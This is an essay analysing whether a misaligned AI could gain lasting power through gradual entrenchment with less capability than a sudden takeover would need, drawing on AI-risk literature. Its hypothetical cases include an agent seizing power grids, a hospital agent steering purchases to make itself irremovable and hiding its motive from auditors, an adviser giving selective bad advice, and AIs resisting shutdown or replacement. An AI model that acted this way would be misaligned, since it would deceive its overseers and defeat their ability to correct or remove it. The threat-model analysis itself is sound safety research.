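# Does gradual AI entrenchment need less capability than a sudden AI takeover?

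## Two ways a misaligned AI could come to hold lasting power

Most writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence describes a takeover in which an AI system with aims its makers never intended overpowers the people who could stop it. A slower route to lasting power has received less attention. People might give an AI system so much work, and arrange so much else around it, that it would be too disruptive to remove, whatever they came to think of its aims. A takeover seems to require a system that can overcome human resistance. On the slower route, people put the system in place themselves, which suggests that a much weaker AI could gain lasting power this way, and perhaps sooner.

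### Agents, aims and the off switch

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some authors call an AI misaligned when its goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and others when it behaves in unintended ways because something is wrong with its objectives. Training can produce misalignment in at least two ways. Developers usually cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it, and the system learns the substitute. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. A system can also learn an aim that matches the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys,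 and in places with plenty of keys it ignored the chests.

Neither agent endangered anyone. Misalignment comes in degrees, and Thorstad points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would already be misaligned. We therefore can't infer from misalignment alone that a system would gain power.

An AI's aims matter most when it is an agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent roughly as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software that lets it act. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, the software carries out the steps, and the model revises the plan based on the results.

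Suppose such an agent has an aim that reaches some way into the future, like keeping a hospital's supply costs down for ten years. If someone switches it off in year two, it can't help with that aim in year six, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if it doesn't fear death or value existing for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used self-preservation as his opening example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals serve almost any final goal. One can therefore predict that many intelligent agents will pursue these intermediate goals without knowing what the agents' final goals are. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes an exception for tasks that an agent can finish by delegating them or by starting a process that runs on without it. He also notes that an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason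 to keep them able to intervene.

Several philosophers doubt that an agent will do something just because doing so would be useful. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says that to argue from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, one must show that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and he finds no argument that shows this. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considered agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards preserving those desires but, by Clark's account, none towards self-preservation. Tarsney defends a limited version of the instrumental convergence thesis. Power is useful for most final goals, but often one cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The thesis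 yields firmer predictions only for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad's objection counts more against sudden takeover than against gradual entrenchment. An AI would need an extreme desire for power to disempower humanity, but a mild preference for staying in service might be enough to make it advise a hospital against keeping a backup. Tarsney's result counts more against gradual entrenchment, because the theory predicts least about agents that are far from absolute power, such as one trying to keep a modest position.

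### Winning a fight, or costing too much to remove

In a *sudden takeover*, AI systems seize control over humanity in a short time and against resistance. For example, an agent that a utility company uses to balance its electricity grid might copy itself to rented servers abroad and spend months working its way into the control systems of power networks, ports and telephone exchanges. Then one night it locks out the operators and demands that governments stand their forces down. Engineers would pull cables, soldiers would retake substations, and other companies would turn their own AI systems against it. The agent would keep control only if it could continue to defeat all these efforts, which would take some mix of hacking, persuasion and perhaps weapons. Bostrom calls the position it needs a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve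 complete world domination.

*Entrenchment* is a state in which removing or replacing an AI system would be so disruptive or expensive that the people entitled to do it don't. For example, a network of twenty hospitals might install an agent to schedule its operating theatres. Waiting lists shorten, and two years later the managers give it purchasing as well. The staff who used to draw up the rotas retire, and nobody replaces them. Suppliers rebuild their ordering around the agent's formats. Then an auditor finds that the agent has been choosing more expensive suppliers whose systems work only with its own. The board could switch it off that afternoon, but the head of surgery expects that this would lead to eighteen months of cancelled operations, so the board votes to keep the agent and watch it more closely.

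The agent's *removal cost* is what the hospitals would lose by switching it off. For the agent to stay, this cost only has to exceed the harm the board expects from keeping it, so the vote depends on what the board knows. If the auditor had found that patients were dying because of the agent's choices, the board might have decided that switching it off was worth the same eighteen months.

One widely used definition of loss of control can be stretched to cover both stories. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Regaining control would be impossible if the grid agent wins and extremely costly with the hospital agent, though one can doubt that the hospital agent operates outside anyone's control while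 a board can still vote it out. The hospital case is also very small, and entrenchment would amount to power over a society only if AI systems held similar posts across much of it.

### Dependence with and without an aim behind it

The hospital board could have reached the same vote even if the agent had no stake in its own future and simply scheduled well. The staff could have gradually left and the suppliers adapted, leaving the hospitals dependent on the agent without any AI having aimed at that. *Deliberate entrenchment* covers only the case in which an AI creates such dependence in order to stay in operation, as the agent did if it chose those suppliers because they tied the hospitals to it. An auditor could not tell from the contracts alone which had happened.

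Clark gives the most explicit account of the deliberate kind. He considers an agent whose overseers can stop it at any time. The agent could comply, make itself indispensable, use negotiation and influence to change people's reasons for intervening, or remove the overseers' power outright. Each option has drawbacks. Making itself indispensable diverts some of the agent's ability into being useful, and people may build substitutes. Removing the overseers' power is the riskiest option, because a failed attempt is the most likely to provoke the shutdown the agent wanted to avoid. Clark compares the options algebraically, without measured values, so his analysis shows that an incentive can exist but not how often an agent would act on it.

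*Gradual disempowerment* happens to whole societies and doesn't require any AI to seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does that work instead, the pressure on them to serve human interests weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of governments funded by oil. Firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent the outcome. But the argument assumes AI that can outcompete people in almost every role in society, which is far more than the hospitals' scheduler can do.

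Clark contrasts his argument with that of Kulveit and colleagues. In both, people end up with formal authority they cannot use. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to competition among many systems, while Clark attributes it to the rational strategy of one agent.

Common official terms blur this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Deliberate entrenchment has an active motive but looks like passive loss of control to the people working with the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) narrows the subject further, to AI that seeks power, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder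 to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is reasonable, but the hospital case suggests a complication, since recovery there is hard even though the agent doesn't resist.

### From one dominant AI to many routes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and, a century later, to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. E. M. Forster's fiction offers an early version of the worry about dependence, in which a Machine keeps its people alive and supplied until they can no longer do without it.

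Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) established the modern picture, in which a single AI becomes far more capable than people at everything that matters and then takes over. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, objected that focusing on one detailed scenario hides the others. An AI needs only enough capability to do the damage in question, and how much is enough depends on the defences it meets. It also doesn't need to escape, because its owners might release it for profit, from conviction, out of misplaced confidence or in desperation. Or it might stay officially confined to giving advice, which nobody dares overrule because it has never been wrong and they would risk their jobs.

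One of Sotala's scenarios, "the gradual takeover", is close to entrenchment. In it, companies and governments turn functions over to AI systems until they depend on them. He assigned this scenario a *high* capability threshold. His threshold marks the point at which an AI turns against people, which differs from the ability it needs to be worth installing, but the high rating is still a reason not to assume that slow routes are easy.

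In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways people could lose control to AI. In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as reported crime instead of actual crime, and gradually lose control without any clear moment when it happens. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems do well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence, and once deployed they gain more by being useful and looking harmless. When people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if it all failed at once, the systems stop cooperating. In this second scenario, entrenchment is a stage on the way to takeover. One commenter on the post objected that such phrasing misleads people into picturing a takeover without robot armies, when by that point any serious army would be robotic and would decide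 the outcome. If so, the slow route eventually needs much of the same force as the fast one.

Kasirzadeh then distinguished "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society until a shock brings it down. Her accumulative path ends in collapse and need not leave any AI in power. A year later, Kulveit and colleagues coined the term "gradual disempowerment". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies quarrel, organise and sometimes reverse course. He supports this with historical parallels, which he offers as heuristics. They are good evidence that the slow scenarios leave out resistance, but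 weaker evidence that resistance would be strong enough to stop them.

### The argument under test

A *capability threshold* is the minimum ability an AI would need to achieve a given outcome in given circumstances. The argument that gradual entrenchment has a lower threshold than sudden takeover is as follows.

1. Takeover requires beating resistance.
2. Entrenchment requires only that removal be too costly.
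3. People create that cost themselves by integrating the AI: they install it, give it access and authority, and rebuild tasks around it.
4. So entrenchment needs less capability.
5. So it becomes feasible earlier.

Jedlička's criticism bears on step 3, because people who organise against AI systems will not build around them. Step 2 does not account for systems that are ruinous to replace but control nothing, such as old billing software, which has no aims to advance. So even a sound argument that AI would become entrenched earlier would not by itself show that it would gain power earlier.

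Step 5 compares dates, so it does not follow from step 4's comparison of abilities alone. There is an *integration lag* between an AI becoming able to do a job and people depending on it for that job. Suppose AI systems become able to overpower governments five years after they become able to run hospital purchasing. If hospitals, banks and ministries take eight years to install the earlier, weaker systems and come to rely on them, takeover becomes possible three years before entrenchment does.

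## What a sudden takeover would require

Whether gradual entrenchment needs less capability than a sudden takeover, and how much less, depends on how much a takeover needs. Estimates of that differ widely. Some writers picture an AI that is better than people at everything that matters. Others think a small lead in one dangerous field could be enough.

### The abilities behind a decisive strategic advantage

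Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by its result, complete world domination, without specifying which abilities would produce it. In *Superintelligence* he lists six abilities an AI might use: improving its own intelligence, planning towards distant goals against clever opponents, manipulating people, hacking into computer systems, inventing technology such as weapons, and earning enough money to buy what it needs. An AI that excelled at the first could use it to acquire the rest, so it would not have to start with all six.

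Carlsmith (2021) sets a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, using three properties to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously.

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It may consist of many smaller systems, so long as together they automate those tasks almost fully.
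- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power would lead to. The system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, lacks this property because its model covers only the Go board.

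Only advanced capability is a measure of strength. Planning and strategic awareness determine whether a system could direct its strength towards gaining power.

Carlsmith thinks a system could be dangerous in this way without being superintelligent, or even as good as people at everything. But he deliberately set his conditions low, so some systems that meet them might not threaten anyone, even acting together. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also treats great harm and takeover as separate steps. One premise of his argument is that misaligned systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a further premise is that this will lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone.

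### Why the threshold moves

A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, illustrates this with chess Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland and would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, but that Germany and its allies in 1941 were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and nobody can check ratings like these, but the comparison shows why an AI's ability to take over would depend on the strength of the rest of the world as well as its own capabilities.

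A sudden takeover requires more capability when defenders have AI too. Suppose an AI agent can break into any power station that human engineers defend. If the stations then install AI systems that fix flaws as fast as the agent finds them, the agent will need to become more capable to keep breaking in. This assumes that the defenders' systems stay on their side. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote that the catastrophe he then found most plausible was something like Christiano's second scenario, a coup by powerful AI systems. In that case, the defenders' best systems would be part of the attack.

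A sudden takeover would require less capability in a fragile world. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, notes that containing a single, easily produced plague can cost millions of dollars, and that defenders have to succeed every time because an attacker has to succeed only once. But he also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system.

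Automation may weaken that protection. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, pointed out that as people automate more infrastructure, an AI can more easily survive without them and has more weak points to attack. When a ministry gives an AI access to its systems, it therefore makes the AI harder to remove and may also reduce the capability a sudden takeover would require.

### Keeping the power on

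An AI that defeated every army would still need electricity and, eventually, new chips. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, describes what it would take for AI systems to supply these without people. A *self-sufficient* AI population is a set of AI systems and supporting machines and factories that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

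In a later post, Planned Obsolescence breaks the path there into three milestones. Each depends on what would happen to a sector's output if people stopped working in it. Farm output would fall by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but they would stand idle without people.

- *Adequacy* is the first point at which the loss is less than 100%. Machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly.
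- *Parity* is the first point at which removing the AI systems would do more damage than removing the people. People may still be better at many important tasks.
- *Supremacy* is the first point at which output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached it, since a human partner can now only hold a computer back.

Cotra applies the milestones to two sectors, AI research and AI production. AI research determines how fast AI systems improve. AI production covers everything needed to make and run them, including chips, chip factories and their equipment, and power plants.

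In 2026, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might already have reached it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just manage it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports her median date for research parity as early 2030, and itself puts a similar milestone in early 2031. She expects research supremacy within a year of parity, because millions of AI researchers would be doing work that thousands of people do today. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, warns against inferring any of this from AI's success at programming. Coding is only part of AI research, and as AI takes it over, staff spend more of their time on other work. Some of it is messy and slow, and AI might take many years longer to master it.

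Production should come later, because it requires robots and factories as well as intelligence. Cotra's median estimate for production parity is mid 2032, with adequacy expected earlier and supremacy later. Redwood Research gives late 2034 for a more demanding version that includes the ability to win wars.

Production adequacy matters most for a takeover that kills or drives out the people. Suppose the agent that seized the electricity grid did this too early. To keep running, it would have to repair power lines, replace worn parts in the generating stations and maintain the buildings that house its chips. More efficient software might let it run more copies of itself on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. After that, it would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build somewhere to house them and find more power to run them.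 If it couldn't do all this with robots, it would eventually shut down. This is why Cotra concludes that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they wiped out humanity.

AI systems could take over without wiping people out, however. Cotra finds it plausible that they could keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They would then have to persuade or force those people to keep working, which would be easier with fewer people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If automation cut that number to thousands or hundreds, a small group of prisoners or willing helpers might be enough.

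Lee doubts that the number will fall that far for a long time. He argues that even if a robot does 99% of a job, somebody still has to be there for the rest, whether in a Chilean mine or a crawl space full of cables. He puts the chance of full self-sufficiency within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten. They disagree partly about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their "brains" aren't good enough, while Lee thinks that their hands are too crude and that they break down too often. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* uses a naive extrapolation to project about 75 million humanoid robots by 2031, but even if that is right, the robots might not be able to do the work.

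They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI on this kind of work, and that future systems may learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, so control over people would be a large part of what such a takeover requires.

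### Does a takeover need superintelligence?

Sotala argues that a sudden takeover doesn't require a superintelligent AI. He thinks people assume superintelligence because an AI that surpasses humanity at everything would surely have the abilities needed to win, which saves them from asking what those abilities are. But if attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one field might be enough. He calls the abilities that could provide this edge *crucial capabilities*. In his example, an AI is better at biological warfare than people are at defending against it, but has only moderate skill at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over what people have abandoned.

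The AI in the example still has the ability to rebuild, which Sotala says any destructive plan needs. He makes an exception for an AI that expects people to destroy it soon. It might attack without knowing whether it could survive afterwards, if it thought its chances were better that way. "Moderate" skill at production may be much more than it sounds, because an AI would need so many mines, factories and power stations.

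How much ability an AI needs also depends on its goal. If its only goal is to calculate digits of pi, it can use methods that kill everyone. If its goal is to make the people now alive happy, it has to take over without killing many of them, which probably takes more skill. An AI that depends on the human economy has a similar problem, because an attack that wrecks the economy also cuts off the AI's supplies.

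Sotala later introduced the term *major strategic advantage* for enough superiority to cause a global catastrophe, such as one that kills ten million people or more. This is a lower threshold than Bostrom's, because an AI could do that much damage and then lose. It is the right threshold for preventing mass deaths, but not for a comparison with entrenchment, because entrenchment leaves an AI in place for years, while an AI that causes a catastrophe might hold no power afterwards.

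### How large a lead is enough?

Kokotajlo tried to show that an AI project could reach Bostrom's higher bar without leaping far ahead of everyone else. He assumed a *soft takeoff*, in which many companies and countries make progress at once and AI changes the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought no project could dominate such a world, because it would have to innovate faster than all the others combined.

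Kokotajlo replied that the leading project could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. He thought a nation thirty years ahead of the rest of the world during the industrial era could have conquered it. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it takes between 3 years and about 4 months, so a lead that long should be enough. Technology companies often have such leads. Kokotajlo expected that a secretive AI company could keep one, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

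He retracted the argument in his 2021 review because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that the world finds 100 useful ideas a year, and that conquering it takes 3,000 ideas that nobody else has, which is thirty years' worth. A company three years ahead has 300. If research becomes ten times faster, the world finds 3,000 ideas in three years, so a three-year lead would be decisive. But the company's 300 ideas now give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it has to build up ten times as many secret ideas while its competitors are speeding up too.

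If every company kept all its discoveries secret, the leader could keep its lead in time. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time between them stays the same. In practice, the leader would take many of its ideas from public research, which helps its competitors just as much. If it made only 10% of its new discoveries itself, its lead in time would shrink dramatically. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

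He still believed that a short lead would be decisive if a project could keep it, and that such leads are common. He also saw two ways around the problem. One company might do about 30% of the strategically important research. Or it might gain control of a government from within, through lobbying, activism and some underhand dealing, and so never need to fight one. He usually imagined that AI systems would have taken over the company by then.

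### How wide the range is

The upper limit on what a sudden takeover would require is fairly clear. Cotra thinks that AI systems could trivially take over once AI production had reached supremacy. By then they would be better than people at any physical task with a measurable result, and every country would depend on an automated military. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested another limit, arguing that an AI that controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by military force alone. Either position would be far more than an AI needs if its opponents are weak or badly organised.

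The minimum capability needed for a sudden takeover is much harder to estimate. If destruction counted as takeover, one crucial capability might be enough in a fragile world, even if the AI were mediocre at almost everything else. To hold lasting power, an AI must also keep itself supplied, either by using robots or by controlling the people who do the work. With robots, it needs at least production adequacy, and Cotra's and Lee's median dates for self-sufficiency are at least forty years apart. With people, it needs enough influence over perhaps tens of millions of workers, or over the governments and companies that already direct them.

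Entrenchment probably needs far less capability than a takeover by robots. The difference is less clear if AI systems take over a government by lobbying and leave everyone in their jobs, because such a takeover would depend on persuasion and people's continued cooperation, as entrenchment would.

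## What entrenchment would require, and what people supply

How much capability an AI needs to become entrenched depends on how hard it must be to remove and how much of the work people do for it. Even a program with almost no abilities can be ruinous to replace. An AI that used being hard to replace for its own ends would need to do more, and people would not knowingly help with all of it.

### Three degrees of entrenchment

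Entrenchment comes in degrees, which differ in who could afford to remove the system.

- *Costly to remove*: the organisation that uses the AI would lose money, time or quality by dropping it, but would still do so for a good enough reason. The AI is safe only from minor complaints.
- *Too costly for one organisation to remove*: the organisation can't bear the loss alone, though a government could cover it, or many organisations could act together.
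- *Too costly for a society to remove*: so many hospitals, banks and ministries depend on the AI, and on one another, that even a government that wants it gone leaves it running.

Suppose the twenty hospitals would lose £200 million by switching off their scheduling agent, and the board expects the agent to waste £150 million on overpriced supplies if it stays, so the board keeps it. If the health ministry then offers £80 million to pay for temporary schedulers, the hospitals' loss from switching off falls to £120 million and the board switches the agent off. But if every hospital in the country used the agent, the ministry's money wouldn't help much, because there would be too few schedulers to hire.

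Competition can also keep an AI in place. A firm that drops its AI may lose customers to firms that keep theirs. A law that made all the firms drop their AI together would prevent that loss, so a society may be able to remove an AI even when any one firm would lose too much by removing it alone.

These degrees measure how hard an AI is to remove, not how much harm it does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates loss-of-control scenarios on severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It calls great damage that people can still contain "bounded" loss of control, and permanent disasters such as human extinction "strict" loss of control. But it uses a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so every scenario on its chart that is hard to stop is also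 very harmful. An entrenched AI might be very hard to stop while doing little visible harm, and the playbook leaves such cases to future research.

### Old banking software as a test

Programs written in COBOL, a programming language from the late 1950s, handle an estimated 95% of US cash machine transactions, according to *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Decades-old code also underlies airline ticketing and pension payments. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) reports that the US Social Security Administration expected to spend three years and about $1 billion upgrading its COBOL, even with help from AI.

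Governments often put such work off. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, identified the ten critical old systems most in need of modernising. By February 2025 the agencies had finished modernising three, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). Two Treasury systems, then 59 and 51 years old, ran on COBOL and another old language that fewer and fewer people can work with. A 60-year-old system at the Department of Defense had no modernisation plan.

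Those three projects suggest that an agency with money and several years to spare can replace a COBOL system, but no society could switch off all its COBOL within days. Removing a system is therefore harder on a short deadline, and people who discover that an AI is misaligned may want it gone quickly.

The programs did nothing to bring this about. A pensions program has no aims, makes no plans and has no model of the world, so it meets none of the three conditions Carlsmith uses to pick out dangerous systems. Anthropic says COBOL is expensive to replace because the code is hard to understand now that most of the programmers who wrote it have retired, and argues that AI can do much of the work of understanding it. IBM disagrees, saying that moving the code can't reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline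 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*. Both companies have products to sell, but both attribute the cost to people, who either forgot how the code works or built systems that are hard to reproduce.

Being hard to remove therefore takes almost no capability. A COBOL program that is hard to remove still has no power, because officials decide who gets a pension and how much. An AI has power only if it can *steer*, which means using its position to bring about outcomes that serve its own aim and that the people it works for did not choose. Entrenchment becomes dangerous when the system can also steer, and steering does take capability.

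The cost of removing an AI limits how far it can steer openly. In the hospital example, the agent could waste almost £200 million before the board would be better off without it, and more if the auditor missed some of the waste. An agent therefore gains room to steer when people depend on it more or see less of what it does. People create most of the dependence themselves, but the agent has to do most of the concealing.

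### What people hand over

Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI's abilities from two things that people grant it. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. *Permissions* are the actions it is allowed to take with them. An AI might be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post there. An AI that tried to take over by force would have to seize most of what people give a useful AI in the course of its work.

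**Access.** The hospitals' IT department gives the scheduling agent logins for the rota and purchasing systems because the agent needs them to do its job. The agent that seized the electricity grid also started with some logins, because a utility company had installed it. But it had to break into the ports, the telephone exchanges and the other power networks, and then keep their engineers out.

**Data.** Staff give the scheduling agent surgeons' calendars and suppliers' prices, and they correct outdated entries. An intruder could copy these records, but the copies would soon be useless unless somebody kept updating them.

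**Authority.** Suppliers fill the agent's orders because the orders come from the hospitals. After a takeover nobody would owe the AI obedience, so it would have to rely on threats, force or forged orders. Armed forces delegate authority too. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) cites a 2012 report on missile defence systems whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

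**Money.** The hospitals pay for the agent's computing and give it a budget to spend. An AI planning a takeover would have to earn or steal its money and hide what it was for. Companies already let software handle very large sums. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Sotala expects some firms to accept such risks whenever the likely profit is high enough.

**Physical upkeep.** Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. They do so for wages, and would have no reason to stop because an AI hospital scheduler had become hard to replace. An AI that took over by force would have to replace these workers or keep them working. Of everything on this list, upkeep by people probably does the most to reduce the capability an entrenched AI needs.

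The agent has legal cover. Its contracts are in the hospitals' name, so a supplier can sue if the board cancels them, and the police will protect the building that houses its computers. During a sudden takeover, the police and the courts would oppose the AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers of human workers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, while few such requirements apply to AI. This gives firms another reason to install AI.

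**Defence against critics.** The head of surgery argued for keeping the agent, although it never asked her to. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have a financial reason to resist some regulation, and that some people with close relationships to chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma around them. A misaligned AI could benefit from this without persuading anyone, whereas one that had openly attacked people would have few defenders left.

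People offer this help because the AI is useful to them, and they can withdraw some of it while keeping the rest. The hospital board could take purchasing away from the agent and leave it in charge of the rotas. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions its task requires, which would leave many systems with little to steer, but they expect commercial and military competition to weaken these limits. To keep steering, an AI would need powers that people can't easily remove without losing work they depend on.

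Stix and colleagues describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI has, or could obtain by itself, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if it is misaligned or malfunctions. People can create this state by trusting a system too much or by trying to keep up with competitors. An AI can also create it by getting around the limits people have set. Gradual entrenchment relies mostly on people's choices, and less on the AI's ability to defeat their precautions than a sudden takeover does.

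### What only the AI can supply

People will not knowingly help an AI pursue an aim they would reject. To pursue such an aim, the hospital agent therefore has to recognise which of its ordinary decisions would make it harder to replace, and hide its reason for making them. It has to hide that reason consistently for years, because one frank explanation to an auditor could expose the aim.

How well the agent must hide its steering depends on who is checking. An auditor who reads a sample of invoices once a year might miss a preference for certain suppliers, while a second AI that reads every decision on the day it is made might catch it within a week. Better oversight therefore raises the capability needed for steering, just as better defences raise the capability needed for takeover.

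The agent's aim must also survive upgrades. If the hospitals install a new model every six months, the agent's logins, budget and contracts may pass to a successor that has no preference among suppliers. The hospitals would be just as dependent on an AI, but that dependence would no longer serve the first model's aim. To hold on to power, the model would have to prevent its replacement, influence its successor or be followed by models that happen to share its aim.

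People may build some of the necessary abilities into AI systems for other reasons. An agent that buys supplies two years ahead has to predict how suppliers and managers will behave, and could use the same skill to predict what an auditor will do. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that training will reward a model for knowing what its supervisors want, what systems like it tend to get wrong and what its own limits are. This knowledge, which they call *situational awareness*, makes a model more useful but would also help a misaligned model avoid detection.

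Nobody yet knows how much of each ability would be enough. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, how they would combine, or at what level they would become dangerous.

### The adviser nobody overrules

Sotala's adviser shows how little an AI might need to become entrenched. A company confines the system and lets it only give advice. Managers check each recommendation at first, but check less often as the adviser keeps being right. Eventually they may lack the time, motivation, knowledge or confidence to check at all. Acting on the advice becomes routine, people find the advice harder to challenge, and the adviser in effect makes the decisions.

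This can happen even when managers are sensible. Suppose a manager choosing between two options is right 80% of the time, her adviser is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the adviser will be right in about 83% of cases, so she should usually follow its advice. Now suppose the adviser deliberately gives bad advice in one case out of fifty, when doing so serves its own aim. Its overall accuracy falls to about 93%, but it will still be right in about 77% of their disagreements, so she still does better by following it than by trusting her own judgement.

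Fear of blame adds to the pressure to follow an AI's advice. Sotala cites Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that officials often follow procedures to the letter so that they can't be blamed for what goes wrong. Following an AI's recommendation would protect them even better. A manager might follow advice she privately thinks is wrong, because if the decision went badly she could point to the AI's record instead of having to explain why she overruled it.

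In Sotala's military example, robots detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust a robot enough to fire wherever it points, they are arguably carrying out its orders, and giving the robot a gun would only remove a formality.

The adviser needs no robots, weapons or money of its own, and no access beyond the information it uses to give advice. It only has to be better than the staff at one kind of decision. But its power is limited, though the company's deference may hide this. It can answer only the questions people ask, and it can safely give bad advice only where the result will look like bad luck. If its mistakes always favour the same supplier, someone who reviews a few hundred of them together may see the pattern, even if each one looks innocent. To hide the pattern, the adviser would have to understand the company's records better than the people and software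 that audit them.

Sotala also imagines a much stronger version. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Google follows a strategy AI's advice and becomes too powerful for society to restrain. The AI writes code that Google's staff find hard to understand, and the code finds and quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google is the world's dominant power. Sotala gives this scenario a high capability threshold. An adviser with modest abilities could become hard to overrule inside one company, but it couldn't secretly sabotage every competitor's AI projects.

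### Systems deployed on trust

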